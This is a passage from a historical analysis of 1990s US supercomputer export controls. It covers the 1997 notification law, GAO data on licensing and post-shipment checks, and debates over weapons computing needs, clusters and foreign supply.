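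Stephen Bryen, who had run the Pentagon's export control office under Reagan, told the 1997 hearing that, as far as he knew, no supercomputer had ended up in the wrong hands before the 1996 change. He wanted to restore individual licences for all supercomputers. The old system had failed to stop some exports of less powerful computers. In December 1996 New World Transtechnology, a small Texas company, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting controlled computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in August 1992. The court fined it $10,000.

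### The law of November 1997

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997, twelve days after the Sun computer came back. The act left the administration's licensing limits in place but gave officials a look at the sales below them:

1. An exporter that wanted to ship a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 without a licence first had to notify Commerce.
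2. Commerce sent the notice to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agencies had ten days to respond.
3. If no agency objected, the exporter could ship the computer without a licence.
4. If even one agency objected in writing, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

The act let a single agency force a full review, though not dictate the result. This gave the security agencies more power than they had in ordinary licensing, where a chair appointed by Commerce made the initial decision when agencies disagreed. The act also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a Tier 3 country.

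Congress also barred the President from raising the 2,000-MTOPS notice level until six months after reporting the change to Congress. This wait did not apply to the licensing limit for civilian buyers. When the administration raised that limit in 1999, exporters still had to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS for another six months.

Supporters of the waiting period wanted time to check the administration's reasoning. Harold Johnson of GAO told the 2000 hearing that officials based new levels on the chips that manufacturers said they would soon mass-produce, rather than on actual sales. Thompson called this a self-fulfilling prophecy because officials treated American companies' production plans as proof that the government could no longer control what those companies produced.

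The computer makers backed a proposal to cut the six-month wait to 30 days. Johnson thought the wait could be shortened but 30 days was too little. GAO had already spent about eight weeks reviewing the latest increase and needed another four to six. Hoydysh answered that the wait forced everyone to rely on forecasts. The agencies took at least three months to agree on a new level, so companies had to predict the market nine months to a year ahead. In the previous round they had failed to foresee how soon a new Apple Macintosh would exceed the limit.

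### The first 938 notices

Notification began on 3 February 1998. GAO reported in September 1999 that exporters had filed 938 notices by 19 March of that year. The agencies cleared 828 of them, or 88%, and sent 101 to licensing. Commerce returned the other nine as incomplete.

| Country | Notices | Cleared | Sent to licensing | Licence approved | Licence denied | Application returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
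| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Others | 207 | 195 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 938 | 828 | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

Returning an application in effect blocked the sale, because the exporter still could not ship without a licence. Commerce returned some applications because the exporter had not supplied more information within 30 days, often about the buyer or the machine's remote users. In other cases the customer cancelled the order, or the exporter substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce did not track which applications exporters resubmitted, but a licensing officer told GAO that very few were. Including denials, the procedure therefore stopped up to 85 sales in their original form, about 9% of those proposed.

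The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 sales and the Defense Department to 55, with some overlap. State objected to 14, Commerce to three and Energy to none. Commerce explained that agencies often did not bother to object once another had done so. Even so, the security agencies found many more problems than Commerce did. Twenty-nine of the arms control agency's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications buyers, which the agency believed had close ties to the army.

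GAO's best evidence that officials could spot risks sellers had missed came from nine proposed sales. The agencies objected to all nine, although the same buyers had previously received high-performance computers without a licence. Four of the buyers were in China, four in India and one in Israel. The Indian cases are weak evidence about the sellers' judgment, because the agencies based those objections on US sanctions imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Commerce added that the nine amounted to only 2.61% of earlier unlicensed exports, and it later approved one of the new sales.

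Officials sometimes knew no more about a buyer than the seller did. In November 1998 the Defense Department warned that reviewers assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A foreign buyer could also appoint an American company to file the notice, and that company might not know who would use the computer. The ten-day review period was too short for officials to check these buyers.

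The procedure also brought few sales under safeguard plans. All 16 approved licences required a plan, but the 828 cleared sales needed no licence and therefore no plan. Fewer than 2% of the proposed sales resulted in a buyer bound by one.

### Delay and lost sales

Hoydysh, co-chair of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, said the manufacturers wanted looser limits only for business servers with two, four or eight processors. They built these machines within a few days of an order, so waiting ten days put them at a disadvantage. A sale to China also required a certificate from the Chinese government, which could take two to six weeks, and Hoydysh said no other country demanded one. American companies could not stock a Chinese distributor because they had to name the final user before shipping. He said foreign competitors, which included four of the world's top ten server makers,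 had none of these problems.

Milhollin was not persuaded, and said that if he were an exporter he would welcome an official who could tell him, for free, within ten days whether a customer was a problem. He pointed out that Commerce met its deadlines in over 90% of dual-use cases and said that it approved over 90% of applications. The approval rate for high-performance computers was far lower, though his figure may have been right for dual-use goods in general. Between January 1998 and March 1999, exporters filed 146 applications for these computers directly with Commerce, in addition to the 101 that followed objections. By GAO's count, Commerce approved 69 of the 247, or 28%, denied 15 and returned 163.

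The two men also disagreed about how much Tier 3 sales mattered to American companies. Milhollin said that Tier 3 took about 5% of American exports of these machines, too little to decide whether a company survived. Hoydysh put Tier 3's share at 10 to 15% of company sales, but said that even 5% mattered because exports paid for the research that kept American technology ahead. He compared losing 5% to a cut of that size in the Pentagon's budget. He also expected sales to grow in Tier 3, which had about half the world's population.

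When Thompson asked whether withholding technical support and training would slow a weapons programme, Hoydysh replied that it "absolutely" could. He supported strict controls on the most powerful computers and thought none should go to Tier 3 countries. But he expected that refusing a small server would only send the buyer to another supplier. He quoted Bryen, who had told the House Armed Services Committee in 1999 that a system that "tilts at windmills" was pointless. Bryen had added that controls should make sense, be enforceable and protect strategic interests, a test Milhollin could also have accepted.

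## Did weapons programmes need the controlled computers?

Refusing to sell a computer can slow a weapons programme only if the programme has work that a slower machine cannot do as well. A country building its first simple bomb had little such work. The question was harder for countries that already had nuclear weapons and wanted better ones, and for conventional projects such as quieter submarines.

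### What simulation adds and why it needs test data

A nuclear test is expensive and tries out only one design, while a computer lets a designer vary a design many times before building anything. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* says that before American designers built and exploded a warhead, they ran the design through the equations for the shock wave that sets it off, the multiplication of neutrons in the chain reaction and, in a hydrogen bomb, the fusion of the fuel. That was the world's richest weapons programme, and a poorer one may need to do far less.

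*The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, a history of supercomputing, distinguishes two main kinds of calculation in weapons work. In a mesh computation, the program divides the warhead into small cells, calculates how conditions in each cell change over a tiny time step, and repeats this for thousands of steps. In Monte Carlo modelling, the program traces many individual neutrons, chooses the outcome of each collision at random according to known probabilities, and adds up the results.

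If a warhead is symmetrical around an axis, a flat slice can represent the whole of it. Damage or ageing on one side breaks the symmetry, so the designer needs a three-dimensional model, which takes much more computing. In an invented example, a mesh for the slice that is 200 cells wide and 200 high has 40,000 cells. Adding 200 cells in the third dimension raises the total to 8 million and takes about 200 times as much work. If a 5,000-MTOPS computer could finish the slice overnight, finishing the full model overnight would take 1 million MTOPS. The Cox committee also put the requirement for complete three-dimensional models at a million MTOPS or more, over 140 times the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 when it reported.

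A fast computer is not enough for weapon design, because the programs rely on approximations that designers adjust to match the results of real explosions. Designers check a program by seeing whether it reproduces the results of a past test. The further a new design departs from anything tested, the less they can trust the program's results. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that no existing computer could run weapon design programs based on the most fundamental physics, and they considered test data more important than computing power.

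By 2004, American laboratories had computers hundreds of times as fast as any whose export to Tier 3 countries had been in dispute. Even so, in their talk *Nuclear Weapons Design Codes*, the Los Alamos specialists Chandler and Berry (2004) said weapon design programs still had a long way to go before they could predict a weapon's performance without nuclear tests. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, called simulation the principal tool for combining test history, laboratory experiments and designers' expertise. A country with few tests and few experienced designers would have had much less data and expertise to combine.

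### First bombs and later ones

Goodman and colleagues wrote that designing a nuclear weapon had never taken enormous computing power, although many people believed it did. The designers of the first American bombs used mechanical calculators for both the simple gun type and the more difficult implosion type. Competent people could do the same again, although a personal computer would make the work much easier. In support, the researchers cited a 1990 technical report by the consultant Jack Worlton, who used its title to call the usual beliefs about supercomputers and nuclear weapons "myths".

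They also cited an April 1995 Energy Department paper, according to which a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run fairly robust weapon simulations if it did nothing else. For second-generation and later weapons, they held that a country needed at least 1,500 MTOPS and nuclear tests. They had already concluded that nobody could control computers below 4,000 MTOPS, so a country developing these weapons could get the computing power it needed more easily than the test data.

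Goodman and colleagues still saw some value in controlling computer exports to countries that already had nuclear weapons. Without tests, such a country would gradually lose confidence in its ageing warheads, and extensive simulation on the fastest computers could partly offset that loss. Denying it those computers would make its arsenal harder to improve or trust. But they added that other countries might choose simpler safety measures that took far less computing than the American approach.

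### The Energy Department's 1998 study

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Departments of Energy and Defense to assess how sales of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries would affect American security. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, finished its study in June 1998, almost two and a half years after the thresholds rose. GAO summarised the findings that September:

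- **China** had the most to gain, particularly if a ban stopped all nuclear testing.
- **India and Pakistan** might now be able to make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had collected data from their underground tests in May 1998.
- **Russia** had less to gain because it had so much testing experience, though the computers could increase its confidence in its existing warheads.
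- **A new nuclear state** would probably manage only rudimentary weapons of simple design, for which personal computers were adequate.

A country that had never run a nuclear test had little to check its simulations against, and one that had run a great many already knew most of what it needed. China had run enough tests to make simulation useful but not enough to do without it, and it had signed the 1996 treaty banning further tests.

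The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Rein In Technology Exports* (1997) said that the Silicon Graphics machines sold to Russia's weapons laboratories were about ten times as powerful as anything the Russians had before, and predicted that they would make warhead design cheaper and faster. That may have been right, but by the Energy Department's reasoning, a tenfold increase in speed was worth less to Russia than it would have been to China.

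The finding on India and Pakistan was awkward for both sides of the export debate. The computers that could help those programmes were slower than many that Commerce had decontrolled for civilian buyers. But the bottom third of their speed range was below the limit even for military buyers, and Goodman and colleagues had judged the whole range uncontrollable.

Commerce told GAO that officials had not received the Energy Department's information before they changed the thresholds, and that people in the department disagreed about how much the computers would help foreign nuclear programmes. GAO found no dissent in the official study. It also reported that scientists at the weapons laboratories had gathered information on the subject before the 1996 change and gave it to GAO on request.

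The laboratories' specialists were the outsiders best placed to judge what a foreign designer could do with a faster computer, because they had done similar work themselves. In the conclusions GAO reported, they forecast possible gains but did not establish that a particular country had used an American computer to improve a warhead, or how many months it had saved.

### How fast American military computers had to be

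The most detailed public evidence on other weapons was the Stanford survey of about 700 American military applications. The table gives examples from Goodman and colleagues, with both columns in MTOPS.

| Task | Computer the Americans used | Least that might do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Designing a rival to the B-2 stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
| Designing the F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
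| Designing a candidate for a joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Tracking missiles from a ship by infrared | 8,980 (for development) | 7,400 (on board) |
| Modelling how sound travels over a shallow sea floor | Up to 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
| Forecasting weather in 45-kilometre detail | 10,625 | Over 10,000 |
| Modelling water flow to make a submarine quieter | 21,125 | 21,125 |

The F-117A had the widest gap between the computer used and the minimum needed. Senior scientists at its manufacturer, Lockheed, estimated that a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, would have been just enough. If running time is inversely proportional to the MTOPS rating, an hour's work on Lockheed's IBM mainframe would have taken the VAX almost ten days.

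American engineers had good reason to pay for faster computers, because expensive staff and test facilities stood idle while they waited for results. Many projects also shared one large computer, so its rating is a poor guide to what a single project needed. A government that was in less of a hurry, paid its engineers less or accepted cruder answers could have managed with a slower computer.

Some work could have taken decades on a slower computer, though. One simulation of how sound passes through a submarine's structure took 10 to 20 hours on a 21,125-MTOPS Cray, and engineers had to repeat it at least 2,000 times, which comes to 2.3 to 4.6 years of continuous running. By the same rule of thumb, a 7,000-MTOPS computer would have needed 7 to 14 years, and a 2,000-MTOPS one 24 to 48. The water-flow model needed at least a gigabyte of memory, a great deal in 1995, and a computer with less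 might not have been able to run it at all.

Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather or tracking a missile approaching a ship, had to be completed by a deadline. Nearly all the computers that Goodman and colleagues examined for direct use in military operations needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000. Many also had to fit inside an aircraft or a ship. By contrast, computers whose export the researchers considered uncontrollable could handle more than two-thirds of the applications in weapons research and testing.

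These results fit some of the official reasons for the controls better than others. President Bush had named codebreaking and submarine warfare in 1992. Goodman and colleagues thought codebreaking could no longer justify any threshold, because a codebreaker can divide the possible keys among many ordinary machines. But the submarine work included some of the clearest cases of a need for the fastest computers.

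The minimum ratings were uncertain because they came from engineers' estimates, which the researchers called rather subjective. On the F-22, for instance, they wrote that the old IBM mainframe could probably have done the job, but also that less capable equipment could not run the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. The survey covered only American projects. A foreign aircraft designer with enough computing power might still have lacked the advanced composite materials for a stealth aircraft, and Goodman and colleagues considered the materials a greater obstacle than the computer. A submarine builder would also have needed new materials, as well as precise machine tools.

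### What the Cox committee concluded about China

The Cox committee tried to connect such requirements to an actual buyer, China. It believed that American computers were most likely to make a difference to China's nuclear weapons. Computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional models, which could help China judge modest changes to a warhead it had already tested, though the committee called the computers' precise value unclear. It thought they might also help China exploit American designs that it said Chinese spies had stolen, including the design of the W-88 submarine-launched warhead. If China had also obtained American test data, it would have needed much less computing power.

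The committee also described many non-nuclear uses. Faster computers would help China explore guidance and stealth for a cruise missile, although it could design one without such computers. The committee had received evidence that China was interested in modelling how chemical and biological agents spread under different weather conditions. It also mentioned radar, codebreaking, battlefield communications and military training.

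For most of these uses, the committee inferred what the Chinese might do from what it knew the Americans did. Some of the American requirements it listed were well beyond the machines China had bought. Processing one kind of radar image took 32,000 to 115,000 MTOPS, and producing maps fast enough for a military operation could take 24,000. About 77% of the American high-performance computers exported to China were below 4,000 MTOPS, and the fastest were around 10,000. The committee made a reasonable case that China had uses for the computers, but a weaker one that China's programmes depended on them.

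### Were computers a "choke point"?

Commerce claimed that computers were not a choke point, meaning a requirement that a country could not work around. It argued that many military applications ran satisfactorily on low-level computers that nobody could control, and that fast computers alone would not improve a country's military industry.

GAO cited the Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies, which officials were supposed to consult when deciding whether to allow a technology to be exported. The list described high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare and as important for developing and using weapons of mass destruction. In a separate plan for its own computing, the department said fast computers cut the cost of fielding new systems and made complex weapons more effective.

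GAO considered the two departments' positions inconsistent, but both could have been right. A technology can make weapons cheaper and better without being essential. Lockheed benefited from its mainframe, though a far slower computer would have been just enough to design the F-117A. The Defense Department's evidence was also about American forces, which had the data, software and skilled people to use a fast computer well.

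Commerce's test was too demanding for judging this policy. Supporters of low thresholds mostly hoped to delay weapons programmes, and refusing an export could do that even if a programme had other ways to do the work. GAO pointed out that neither the law nor the regulations required a product to be a choke point before the government could control it. But evidence that a computer was useful did not establish that refusing it would cause a delay long enough to matter.

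No public study measured how much the controls slowed any weapons programme. Such a study would have had to compare the programme's actual progress with its likely progress had it obtained the computers, and to separate the effect of computing from shortages of test data, materials and trained people. Outsiders rarely know enough about a secret programme to do that. American officials had not taken the first step of working out how particular countries would use the computers for purposes other than nuclear weapons.

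The Defense Department's half of the assessment that Congress ordered was still unfinished in September 1998, partly because Commerce supplied information the department had requested only after 1 July. GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense report on how countries of concern used high-performance computers, at what performance levels, and what threat this posed. The department replied that it had already done so in 1995, but its former deputy assistant secretary for counterproliferation policy had told GAO that it made no threat assessment then because nobody had asked for one.

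## Could clusters and upgrades replace the controlled computers?

A weapons programme that could not get a licence for a 10,000-MTOPS computer might have tried to assemble the same power itself. It could buy a smaller machine below the threshold and add processors after delivery, or link many ordinary computers into a cluster. Upgrading produced the same computer that Washington would have refused to license, while a cluster was a different kind of machine that ran some problems far more slowly than its total MTOPS suggested.

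### Adding processors after delivery

The workstation makers' larger machines of the mid-1990s had several processors that shared one memory and one operating system. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that owners could upgrade most of these machines by switching them off, inserting new processor boards and restarting them. Cray's CS6400 accepted new processors while it was running. Programs usually needed no changes after an upgrade. According to Johnston, the American Electronics Association complained that anyone could swap a board with faster processors into a mid-range workstation, like "a Lego set", and turn it into a supercomputer.

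A machine's design limited how far its owner could upgrade it. Processors that share a memory compete for access to it, so manufacturers could not keep adding more. The maximum was 12 processors for Hewlett-Packard's T-500, 36 for Silicon Graphics' Challenge series and 64 for the CS6400. Up to that limit, a buyer who upgraded in secret lost nothing in performance or convenience.

In 1998 GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had upgraded an exported American machine in violation of the rules. The agencies offered no evidence of this, but they were poorly placed to notice, because even the manufacturers could lose track of such upgrades. Illicit upgrading was clearly possible, but how common it was remains unknown.

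GAO suggested that the government consider requiring manufacturers to modify machines bound for Tier 3 so that they could not accept extra processors. It found no government review of the idea. Goodman and colleagues had described in their 1994 paper with Russian specialists how this might work for transputers, British microprocessors with built-in links for connecting to one another. A manufacturer could end the links on each circuit board before they reached its edge, so that processors on one board could work together but not with those on other boards. Disabling the links completely was impractical because they were part of the chip.

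### How a cluster divides a problem

The computers in a cluster do not share memory. Each holds part of the data, and when it needs data held by another, it has to wait for a message over the network. The wait depends on the network's latency (the delay before a message arrives) and its bandwidth (how much data it carries per second). In 1995, Goodman and colleagues judged cluster networks to be 10 to 100 times worse on both measures than the links inside more tightly connected machines.

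Some jobs hardly use a cluster's network. Ray tracing, for example, draws realistic pictures by following many separate rays of light, so each machine can process its own batch of rays and the results can be collected at the end. A weather model is harder to divide because the wind in one region depends on the pressure in the next.

Suppose a laboratory links 16 workstations of 500 MTOPS each, or 8,000 MTOPS in total, to run a weather model. The model divides the map into a grid and calculates the weather in small time steps. One workstation would need 1.6 seconds to compute a step. The laboratory gives each workstation a sixteenth of the map, which cuts the computing time to 0.1 seconds. But after every step, each workstation has to exchange the values along the edges of its piece with its neighbours. If the exchange takes 0.3 seconds, each step takes 0.4 seconds in total, and the 16 workstations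 run the model only four times as fast as one.

The table compares this with other arrangements. The last column gives the rating of a single computer that would finish the job equally fast, if speed is proportional to MTOPS.

| Arrangement | Computing per step | Exchange per step | Speed-up over one workstation | Equivalent single computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 workstations, independent calculations | 0.1 s | None | 16 | 8,000 MTOPS |
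| 16 workstations, weather model | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 4 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| 64 workstations, weather model | 0.025 s | 0.3 s | 4.9 | 2,460 MTOPS |
| 16 processors with links 100 times as fast, weather model | 0.1 s | 0.003 s | 15.5 | 7,770 MTOPS |

With 64 workstations, the laboratory has a theoretical performance of 32,000 MTOPS, but the model runs only 23% faster than it did with 16. The workstations spend more than 90% of their time waiting for the network.

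The CTP formula would give the 16 workstations the same rating whatever the laboratory used them for. Its discounts for extra processors would reduce their combined rating from 8,000 to at most 6,125 MTOPS, which is too low for the independent calculations and three times too high for the weather model.

The limited evidence from real clusters in 1995 fit this pattern. Goodman and colleagues cited studies in which about 16 workstations matched more tightly connected machines on many applications. Clusters did well on ray tracing, image analysis and some fluid-flow problems. They could not compete with traditional supercomputers on weather prediction, shallow-water modelling or certain large systems of equations that are hard to divide.

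Weapons work included both kinds of problem. A Monte Carlo program follows each neutron separately, so a cluster can divide the neutrons among its machines, much as it does with rays of light. A mesh program that simulates a warhead is hard to split up, like the weather model, because each cell affects its neighbours at every step.

A cluster can also help with a job that is hard to divide but must be run many times, because each machine can handle separate runs. The submarine sound simulation required 2,000 runs, which would have taken a Cray 2.3 to 4.6 years. A 500-MTOPS workstation would need about 18 to 35 days for a single run, but 100 of them could finish all the runs in one to two years if the runs were independent and each fitted into a workstation's memory.

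### What India, China and Russia built

India, China and Russia all built their fastest machines by combining processors. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which Goodman and colleagues called the first supercomputer from a third-world country. Its designers used commercial transputers and Intel's i860 processor. With 64 processors, the Param had a peak speed of 1.5 gigaflops (billion floating-point operations per second), which is the speed it would reach if every processor were always busy.

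Estimates of the Param's performance varied. In 1998 GAO reported that US Energy Department officials believed it could reach about 2,000 MTOPS but had been unable to get access to test it. Part of the difficulty was that the machine was built from identical modules, so its speed depended on how many it had. MTOPS and megaflops are roughly comparable, so a 64-processor Param would rate about 1,500 MTOPS, and one with four times as many processors could rate several times higher.

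China's National Defense Science and Technology University completed the Galaxy-I in 1983 and the 400-megaflop Galaxy-II in 1992. At least a dozen other Chinese institutes were working on machines with multiple processors, many of them using Western chips. GAO reported an estimate that the Galaxy series and another series, Dawning, initially performed at about 2,500 MTOPS. China announced that its latest Galaxy reached 13,000 MTOPS, but US officials could not confirm this. The announced figure was almost twice the US limit at the time for civilian buyers in Tier 3, while the estimate was slightly above the limit for military buyers.

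Russia had the longest experience but had achieved the least with it by the 1990s. The most powerful Soviet computer to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, used ten processors to reach 94 megaflops. In the early 1990s, the institute that designed it built four units of a faster machine, the MKP, then stopped for lack of paying customers. The head of the Elbrus programme went to work under contract for Sun Microsystems. Another institute, Kvant, combined 32 Intel i860 processors and said its design could accommodate 512.

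An Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer that ran at more than 2,000 MTOPS. Other observers placed the country three to ten years behind the West. Russian factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western chips had over a million. However, Russian engineers could by then buy Western processors. They mainly lacked money and customers.

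All three countries also had to write software. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the programs that managed its parallel computers, and Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1994 that the hardware was "all but useless" without them. India's Center for Development of Advanced Computing, which built the Param, employed more than 100 software developers. Foreign engineers also received technical details of new chips later than the manufacturers' biggest customers did. Goodman and colleagues expected these engineers to stay at least several months behind American practice, and probably years behind on the more advanced machines.

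### Did American refusals give India its supercomputer?

The cancelled Cray sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore is the best-known case for the view that controls backfired. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reported that the Indian government had tired of licensing battles in Washington and put $10 million into developing its own supercomputer, the Param. Cray could not find another buyer for its machine, which was based on 11-year-old technology.

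But the Bangalore dispute cannot have started India's effort, because the dispute began around the end of 1990 and Goodman and colleagues dated serious Indian work on parallel computers to the late 1980s. An Indian team had probably built a small four-processor machine as early as 1986. The year-long deadlock over the weather service's Cray fits the timing better. Goodman and colleagues attributed the effort to the constraints that came with American export controls and to the high price of foreign supercomputers. Export controls therefore probably encouraged the Param, but India might have built something like it anyway.

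The Param's low price also helped it sell abroad. It cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. By March 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. Cray's Lisa Kjaer told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers.

Auerbach also reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy. That figure probably compares peak speeds. If 64 processors reached 1.5 gigaflops, the largest version, with 256, would reach 6 gigaflops. One twenty-eighth of that is 214 megaflops, close to the peak of a single Cray processor of the late 1980s. But well-tuned programs typically reached 80 to 90% of peak speed on a Cray and only 10 to 20% on a parallel machine. At those rates, the Param would have been three to seven times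 as fast as the Cray, and it might have been no faster on problems that were hard to divide among processors.

Gary Milhollin drew the opposite conclusion to Kjaer's. He told Auerbach that India's having to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". If someone could make a pistol, he said, that was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. His comparison depends on the Cray being the better computer. The Cray was easier to program and did well on a wider range of problems, but India's Param had the higher peak speed.

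Milhollin's argument about the expense and effort was stronger. The refusal made India spend money, several years and the time of many skilled programmers on a machine that was harder to use. But the delay happened only once, and the new machine, the Param, was permanently free of American conditions. It had no safeguard plan, so Indian scientists could run nuclear weapons calculations on it without asking anyone, and India could sell it to countries such as Iran.

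### Foreign supply in 1998

GAO found few supercomputer suppliers outside the United States that mattered to Tier 3 buyers. Five years earlier, Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce had told Auerbach that the idea of the United States as the only supplier was outdated.

GAO identified three Japanese companies that competed with American ones worldwide. Two said they had sold nothing to Tier 3 countries. The third, Fujitsu, reported its sales by region, so GAO could not tell whether it had sold anything to those countries. A German company had sold a few machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. A British company could make such machines but had never sold one outside the European Union. The American companies' subsidiaries told GAO that they competed mostly with one another. None reported losing a Tier 3 sale to a foreign manufacturer for any reason, including licensing delays.

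The companies had an interest in exaggerating their losses, so their answers are good evidence that foreign manufacturers were taking little business from them. But GAO's inquiry was about finished computers, and a country that could buy the parts did not need a foreign supplier of complete machines. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commented that the United States itself helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. India had built the Param with American processors, and both Chinese series that GAO described relied on American technology.

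### Clusters after 1998

Clusters of standard parts were improving quickly while GAO was writing. In April 1998 scientists at Los Alamos built one called Avalon from 70 commercial Alpha processors in four days for $150,000. Its rating was 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit for Tier 3. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, and the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000.

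These ratings were well above the new Tier 3 limit of 28,000 MTOPS, and such clusters led GAO to conclude in December 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos said they were in contact with foreign builders who were solving the same kinds of technical computing problems, and that people in China, India and elsewhere had the necessary expertise. GAO's report included a picture of a cluster at India's Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research. It also described an Indian facility that advertised its own design for linking workstations and was on Commerce's list of buyers that posed an unacceptable risk of diversion to weapons programmes.

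The 70,000 figure was a theoretical rating, and neither Indian example included a measured speed. The Los Alamos officials added that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A computer centre has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between processors, disks and long-term storage. Manufacturers supplied software for this with their machines, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of it by hand.

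Experts from industry and government had been more sceptical of clusters when they met in October 1997. Most thought that a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large network of ordinary processors, and that by then the best computers would be about ten times as fast. They also thought that for many important problems, such a network would not be competitive however much the software was rewritten.

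Part of that judgement was out of date by 1999. Free standard software for passing messages between computers was available, and students were learning to use it in university courses. By one estimate, the best networks on the open market had reached at least half the speed of the links inside commercial parallel machines. If the exchange in the weather example took 0.006 seconds, twice as long as on the fast links, 16 workstations would do the work of 15. A laboratory that bought a good network could therefore use a cluster for many problems that clusters could not have handled in 1995, as long as it could adapt its programs.

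US officials still disagreed about what clusters meant for the controls. The State Department cited clusters in defending the 2002 increase, but GAO pointed to an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that concluded a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. GAO added that countries of concern had found it difficult to build computers between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS on their own. This is compatible with GAO's 2000 report, in which the largest cluster described was below that range. Clusters had overtaken the 1999 and 2000 thresholds, but there was less evidence that restricted countries could match the machines that the 2002 increase released from the controls.

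On the whole, the case for looser controls grew stronger after 1998. For codebreaking, Monte Carlo calculations and long series of independent design runs, a buyer could replace a controlled computer with a cluster of uncontrolled ones at modest cost, and a higher total rating meant more work done. The case was weaker for mesh simulations and military weather forecasts. Faster networks narrowed the gap between clusters and single machines, but a single machine still took less programming effort and ran a wider range of problems well. A navy that needed a fast computer on board a ship also could not use rooms full of personal computers. Refusing a sale could still delay buyers with these needs, though by less each year as networks improved.

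## Could inspectors tell what an exported computer was used for?

A buyer who signed a safeguard plan promised to use the computer only for approved work. By 1998 the US government relied mainly on post-shipment verifications to detect breaches, in which an official visited the buyer's site and looked at the machine. The official could usually establish whether the computer was still there but could learn very little about what it had been used to calculate.

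### What happened on a visit

Commerce sent export enforcement agents from the United States, typically in pairs, on trips of two or three weeks to one or more countries. Commercial officers at American embassies and consulates made other visits. The agents also had other work on these trips, such as checking buyers before Commerce licensed a sale and explaining American export rules to local businesses.

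Inspectors made few visits at first. According to GAO, embassy officials checked 20 digital computers in the three calendar years before its 1998 review, and special teams from Washington made 19 visits to high-performance computers in 1997. The November 1997 law required checks on computers above 2,000 MTOPS exported to Tier 3 countries, whether or not the sale had needed a licence, but set no deadline.

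GAO summarised the guidelines that Commerce gave its officials. They were to find out:

- the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether the owner had upgraded it
- its location, with a full address and a contact person if the buyer had resold it or passed it on
- whether its use matched the stated purpose
- whether anyone had remote access, and if so, who and why
- whether it stood in a secure area, and whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial business
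- whether anything else seemed inconsistent with the stated use, such as military owners or operators, or work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

An observant official with no technical training could do much of what is on this list, such as copying a serial number from a cabinet or asking why an insurance company had armed guards. Upgrades were harder to spot, because a cabinet with extra processors looks the same from outside. To judge what the computer was used for, the official relied largely on the owner's account and on whether the surroundings were consistent with it.

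Commerce rated a check favourable if an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or licence exception, so the rating meant only that nothing looked wrong on the day of the visit. Commerce rated a check unfavourable if the official found that the computer's actual use differed from the intended one, and it could then investigate.

### The first year of compulsory checks

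American companies reported 390 exports under the new law in the year to 17 November 1998. Commerce completed checks on 104 of those computers, or 27%, and rated every one of them favourable. The figures by country come from GAO:

| Country | Computers exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
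| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Others | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce Department teams went to Russia twice in fiscal 1998 and to Israel, Egypt and India once each, but not to China. In Tier 3 countries other than China, officials had checked 103 of 199 computers and had plans or pending requests to check about 90 more. The law set no deadline for these checks.

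The score was perfect partly because Commerce counted only completed checks. In an unfinished check, officials had found signs that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of the export rules, and Commerce opened an investigation. Counting those two, officials had found possible diversions of two of 106 computers, or about 2%. Both had apparently gone to someone other than the approved user, which is the kind of violation that visits detect best.

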